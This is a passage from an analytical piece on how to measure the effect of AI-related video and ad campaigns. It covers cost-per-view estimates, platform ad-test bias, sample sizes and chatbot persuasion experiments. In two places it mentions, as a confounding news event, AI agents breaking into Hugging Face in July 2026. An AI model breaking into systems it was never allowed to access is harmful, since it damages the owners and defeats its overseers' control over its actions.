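| Estimated minutes watched | 31.6 million |
| Estimated cost | $1 million |
| Minutes per dollar | 31.6 |
| Audience quality × fidelity × alignment | 12 × 1 × 1 |
| Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar | About 380 |

By comparison, Abramovitch and Chen estimated that a Super Bowl ad gets about 8 minutes of viewing per dollar before any adjustment for quality.

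Miles disputed both main inputs. He had received only about $300,000 in funding, and the estimate left out his videos for another channel, Computerphile. With those included, he counted nearly 144 million minutes. His numbers would raise the result to about 5,700, or 15 times the original. Chen replied that the $1 million was also meant to cover the value of unpaid work. Including that work is reasonable, but its value is another guess.

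The quality scores can change the result just as much. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's TikTok account an overall score of 0.1, while Trazzi gave it 1. Trazzi estimated the account's total viewing at 4.15 million minutes, and Abramovitch estimated its cost at $26,000. With those figures, the account produced 16 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar on Abramovitch's score and 160 on Trazzi's. Neither score is based on data about what viewers learned or did.

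Abramovitch and Chen called the work a first attempt and said it shouldn't cause large changes in funding. But others have used similar figures to promote new projects. Mox, which planned a three-month fellowship for 20 creators, advertised about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar as "an opportunity for attention arbitrage".

### Whether attention is a fair substitute for change

Readers of the post objected that people can watch a video without changing. One reader, lucia, argued that the calculation focused on consumption instead of impact. Percy, who makes interactive training videos, pointed out that YouTube provides no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their beliefs, and suggested that the title should refer to cost per view. Percy prefers to ask viewers questions at the start and end. This collects opinions, but without a control group it can't show what caused any change.

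Abramovitch agreed that minutes watched were a stand-in for what donors want, such as career changes, protests or letters to the government. The disagreement was over how good a stand-in they are. Michael Dickens, another reader, suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. Abramovitch thought later minutes were worth only slightly less, and asked when anyone had acted because of a video lasting a minute or less.

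The formula counts sixty people who each watch for a minute the same as one person who watches for an hour, and nobody has tested whether the two are equally valuable. If Dickens is right, the formula undervalues TikTok clips, which give many people their first minute of exposure. If people act only after long exposure, it undervalues podcasts instead.

*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) proposed directly counting the actions viewers take. The YouTube channel Siliconversations made a video urging viewers to email their representatives about AI through a tool built by ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A ControlAI collaboration with another channel, Rational Animations, got 1.4 million views. At the same rate, it would have produced 35,000 emails, but Trazzi understood from people involved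 that it led to far fewer emails than the Siliconversations video.

The comparison shows that a video's view count can be a poor guide to how many people act on it. It doesn't show that Siliconversations has a more valuable audience, because its whole video was about sending an email. Counting emails also favours quick actions over slow ones. Trazzi acknowledged that someone may take years to change career, and that a video which led to no emails could have been the first step.

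*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) gives the best argument for counting views. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A video with 100 times the audience and half the effect per person would therefore have 50 times the total effect. This makes views useful for comparing messages that all work to some degree, but a sponsor whose video has no effect on viewers gains nothing from a larger audience.

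A proposal on the funding site Manifund would improve the formula by holding watch parties in Berkeley and having experts and other raters assess the videos. This could replace some of the guesswork in the scores, but people who attend an AI safety watch party in Berkeley are very different from people who come across a clip on TikTok.

### Guesses, volunteers and missing control groups

Researchers who survey viewers only before and after a campaign can mistake the effect of a news story for an effect of the campaign. Suppose an AI safety group had surveyed its viewers in early July 2026 and again in August. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between the two surveys, so worry might have risen even if nobody had watched the group's videos. A control group that hadn't seen the videos would have heard the same news, so subtracting its change from the viewers' change would remove the effect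 of the break-in.

Respondents may also work out what the researchers hope to find. In the experiment on following creators, 73% of participants thought one of its purposes was to learn how creators affect political attitudes. But knowing the purpose doesn't necessarily distort people's answers. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 people, in which telling participants the hypothesis did not change the results. Chmel's team also found nearly the same effects among people who had falsely reported voting as among those who had reported accurately. If participants had been trying to please the researchers, the effects would probably have been larger among those who had falsely reported voting.

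*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites research suggesting that fears about asking people the same question twice are also overstated. These findings make survey experiments more believable, but they don't make up for the lack of a control group in a before-and-after study.

People who subscribe to an AI safety channel are likely to be more worried about AI than average, so a poll of subscribers would find plenty of worry even if the videos had no effect. Advertisers also choose their audiences. If Build American AI advertises where opposition to data centres is growing, comparing places with and without the ads could make it look as if the ads caused the opposition.

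### When the platform chooses who sees each ad

An advertiser can compare two messages with an A/B test, in which the platform randomly divides users into two groups and makes each group eligible to see one version. But not everyone in a group sees the ad. On Facebook and Instagram, ads compete in an auction for each space, and Meta's system favours ads that it predicts the user will respond to. The two versions can therefore reach different kinds of people, which can make the comparison unfair.

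Suppose 4% of people over 50 and 1% of younger people click on an ad about electricity bills, whatever its wording. If 80% of the people who see version A are over 50, its click rate is 3.4%. If only 40% of those who see version B are over 50, its rate is 2.2%. The advertiser may conclude that A is much better written, although the wording made no difference.

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) compared the audiences reached by different ads in 181,890 A/B tests, using characteristics such as age, sex and past activity. In 22% of the comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

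Meta also offers Lift tests, which include a control group that doesn't see the ad. When the ad wins an auction for someone in that group, Meta shows the next-best ad instead. Both groups go through the same selection, so they remain comparable. In 3,204 of these tests, only 0.16% of comparisons passed the 0.2 SD threshold.

Four of the five researchers work for Meta at least part-time, and the company benefits if advertisers trust its tests. Still, the design of a Lift test gives good reason to expect balanced groups. The test's result applies to the people Meta's system selected for the ad, so it might not hold for the same ad on TikTok.

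Researchers can make A/B tests fairer. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in tests whose versions had identical targets, budgets, bids and placements, but only three tests in their main sample met the strictest conditions. They found another 17 in two years of records. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field experiment on social media comments, split its budget evenly, launched every ad at once and tried to show each user only one. It also ran the ads for several weeks, with enough money to reach nearly everyone in the chosen area, which limited the system's ability to select who saw them.

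### Sharing between groups and private feeds

The more people share a video, the more an experiment can underestimate its effect, because even with random assignment, people in the control group may see it. If watching a video moves opinion by 4 percentage points and everyone in the treatment group watches it, the difference between the groups should be 4 points. But if friends send the video to a quarter of the control group, that group's opinion moves by 1 point on average, and the measured difference falls to 3.

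Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole towns instead of individuals, but this requires a larger sample because people in the same town tend to have similar opinions. With 200 respondents per town and a correlation of 0.01 between their answers, the study needs about three times as many people as one that assigns individuals.

Some effects spread even beyond the towns where the ads run. An ad campaign that gets national news coverage, or makes a candidate talk about AI, can influence people everywhere. The experiment would then find little difference between towns with and without ads, although opinion had shifted in both.

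Each user's feed is also private and different from everyone else's. A sponsor can count how often its own video appeared, but it can't tell what else those viewers saw that day. Someone who watched a warning about AI and then five funny AI clips had a different experience from someone who watched the warning alone. Outside researchers usually need the platform's help or the user's permission to learn what else a user saw.

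### How many people a study needs

Small effects require very large samples. For a yes-or-no question, a useful rule is:

people needed in each group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ effect²

Here p is the share who say yes, written as a decimal, and the effect is the difference between the groups. Using 16 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Detecting a 1-point change from about 50% requires 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01², or 40,000, people in each group. If only a tenth of the treatment group sees the message, the average effect across the group falls to 0.1 points. Each group then needs 4 million people, because dividing the effect by ten multiplies the required sample by a hundred.

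| Share of the group that sees the message | People per group for a 4-point effect on viewers | People per group for a 1-point effect on viewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2,500 | 40,000 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| 10% | 250,000 | 4 million |

Most studies of AI messages are much smaller. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a registered experiment, planned for 250 people in each main group. By the same rule, comparing two such groups would reliably detect only differences of about 13 percentage points or more on a yes-or-no question, or a quarter of a standard deviation or more on a scale. Groups of that size may be large enough to measure the effect of a long, forceful message that everyone reads, but they are far too small for an ad in a feed.

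Adjusting for people's earlier answers would roughly halve these sample sizes if earlier and later answers correlated at 0.7. But 2 million people per group is still too many for almost anyone except a platform to study.

Uncertainty about reach also makes it hard to estimate the effect per person. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric, estimates how often rhetoric that assigns blame persuaded people to donate. If everyone who could have encountered the rhetoric did, it persuaded 0.94% of those who wouldn't otherwise have donated. If only a tenth encountered it, the figure rises to about 9.45%. A campaign that doesn't know how many people noticed its ads faces the same uncertainty.

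A recent chatbot experiment shows how hard it is to reach people even when researchers control the whole platform. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 Americans used. For eight weeks, one group's version looked for natural chances to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Some other participants used a normal version, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

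The single conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for the eight weeks of subtle persuasion. Five weeks into the experiment, only a third of the persuasion group had encountered the subject. The researchers added economic news and suggested questions to encourage conversations about it, but 40% of the group never encountered it.

Low reach explains only part of the gap. Adjusting for it roughly doubles the effect, to 0.068 SD, which is still less than a fifth of the single conversation's effect. The messages were also weaker. The median conversation included 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive one. An ad that someone half-watches between other videos probably loses much of its effect in the same way.

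The experiment was large by academic standards, but it couldn't measure small effects on votes precisely. When Velez and colleagues treated one question as a hypothetical ballot measure, the estimated effect of subtle persuasion was 1 percentage point, with a range from −1.6 to 3.7. A study that precise would reliably detect only effects of nearly 4 points or more.

### What caused the rise in worry about AI

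National polls show that worry about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023 and has since grown among young adults. But many things changed during those years, so the polls can't make up for the lack of experiments.

| Possible cause | When it happened | Why it is hard to isolate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal use of chatbots | From 2023, with rapid growth after 2024 | People heard more news about AI as they began to use it |
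| Fear for jobs | Growing between 2024 and 2026 | It may be a cause of general worry or a result of it |
| Data centres | Local disputes in 2025 and 2026 | Industry ads went to some of the states with disputes |
| Paid campaigns | Mostly from August 2025 | Sponsors on both sides were active at the same time |
| The Hugging Face break-in | July 2026 | It came shortly before the data-centre ads and the midterm elections |
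| Party leaders | Throughout the midterm campaign | Leaders may follow voters' opinions as well as shape them |

Timing can rule out a cause if opinion changed before the cause appeared. The break-in can't explain the concern that Pew found among young adults in June 2026, and Leading the Future didn't exist when national concern jumped in 2023. But timing can't show how much each of several earlier causes contributed. If worry rises by 6 points in a year with more job losses, more chatbot use and more ads, each might have added 2 points. Job losses could just as easily have added 8 points and the ads taken away 2.

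The same problem affects the party gap, which was much wider in AP-NORC's September poll than in YouGov's at the start of summer. Republicans might have followed their leaders, or much of the difference might have come from the pollsters using different methods.

National concern about AI has hardly moved since 2023. This could mean that the campaigns had no effect, or that warnings raised worry while reassurances lowered it by the same amount.

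Even an unusually successful video can have too small an effect on national opinion for a typical poll to detect. *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, made by 80,000 Hours, passed 10 million views by March 2026, according to Messinger and Floyd (2026), in *New Video*. If every view came from a different American adult, and the video made 5% of them worried who weren't before, the share of American adults who were worried would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points. A poll of a few thousand people has a margin of error of about 2 points.

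At that rate, raising national worry by 1 point would require reaching 54 million adults. It would be hard for one campaign to get that many people to watch a message closely. All the AI videos in people's feeds, combined with ordinary news coverage, might reach enough people, so the evidence doesn't rule out a large role for social media, though it's unlikely that any single sponsor caused the trend.

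### When opinions and behaviour respond differently

Even accurate measures of opinion may not show how a campaign affects what people do. In the experiment with American parents, a warning changed beliefs about AI without changing what parents would pay for it. Research on petitions suggests that there can also be a large effect on action and only a small one on opinion.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Most participants talked for about seven minutes with a chatbot that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, while a control group talked with one about a neutral subject. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty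 and facial recognition, but not the dangers of advanced AI.

In the second experiment, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points but increased support for the petitions by only 0.15 standard deviations. They also made people 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct a small donation to the group behind the petition. In the first experiment, signing rose by 12.8 percentage points, and people gave that group an average of 8 pence more from their own bonus.

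An approach's effect on opinions was only weakly related to its effect on signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of chatbot and instructions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

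The two correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With only eight strategies, even a correlation of 0.6 could easily have been due to chance. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any link with opinion harder to detect.

A further result helps to explain the difference. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did. Supporters had little room to become more favourable, but many could still be persuaded to act. (The researchers checked whether limits of the rating scale explained the pattern and found that they did not.)

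AI safety groups are in a similar position, since most Americans already worry about AI but few treat it as a priority. A group that tests its videos only by asking viewers how worried they are might choose one full of facts over one that would get more people to contact their representatives. An industry-backed group that wants to reassure sceptics has more reason to measure opinions.

Signing a petition is a small step, and the effects would probably be smaller for a harder action, such as attending a town meeting about a data centre. The participants were also paid to take part in the conversation, and a short video, unlike a chatbot, can't answer a viewer's objections. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for measuring action separately than for any estimate of how much action a video would produce.

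### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would show people real messages in their own feeds and then measure their opinions and actions. Researchers could do much of this without a platform's cooperation, because advertisers can upload lists of people they want to reach. The researchers could recruit volunteers, survey them and randomly divide them into three groups. Over two months, they would show one group warnings about AI, another group reassurances, and the third group neither.

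The researchers would have to survey everyone in each group, including those who never saw an ad. The platform could then choose who sees the ads without biasing the comparison, since the researchers would have formed the groups beforehand. They would be measuring the intention-to-treat effect.

If half of each treatment group noticed the ads, and noticing them changed opinion by 2 points, the average effect would be 1 point. Detecting that effect would require 40,000 people per group, or about 20,000 after adjusting for earlier answers. In Velez's experiment, about 81% of participants completed the final survey. At that rate, researchers would need to recruit roughly 75,000 people to finish with 60,000.

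If each survey cost $5 per person, four rounds would cost about $1.5 million. Showing 50 ads to each of 50,000 people would add about $63,000 at the price political campaigns paid on Meta's platforms in 2020. The total would be about 3% of the cash that Build American AI held when it began its data-centre campaign.

The surveys should cover several subjects and come from an organisation with no visible connection to the ads, so that participants are less likely to link the two. One round should take place straight after the ads end, another after two months and the last after six. In a separate test, Velez's team found that a conversation about social media shifted opinions by 0.168 SD, of which 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. A single follow-up would show that an effect had shrunk, but not whether it was still shrinking.

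To measure action, the final survey could offer people a link for emailing a member of Congress and a small sum to divide between organizations with opposing views on AI. Changes in rare actions can be detected with smaller samples than changes of the same size in divided opinions. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% in the share who send an email takes only about 4,000 people per group. Official records could show who voted.

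Also testing the same messages in a short survey experiment would show how much of their effect disappears in ordinary life. Researchers could then better interpret the many cheap studies that already exist. If an ad moved opinion by 4 points in the survey and 0.4 points in the feed, they would have a first estimate of how much to discount the results of similar tests.

This design wouldn't work as well for studying sponsored creators. Researchers could pay to show a creator's video to people on their lists, but most of those people would be unfamiliar with the creator. Measuring the effect on loyal followers would require the platform to hide the sponsored video from a random part of the creator's audience. Platforms already withhold ads from control groups in Lift tests, so they could probably do the same with a sponsored video.
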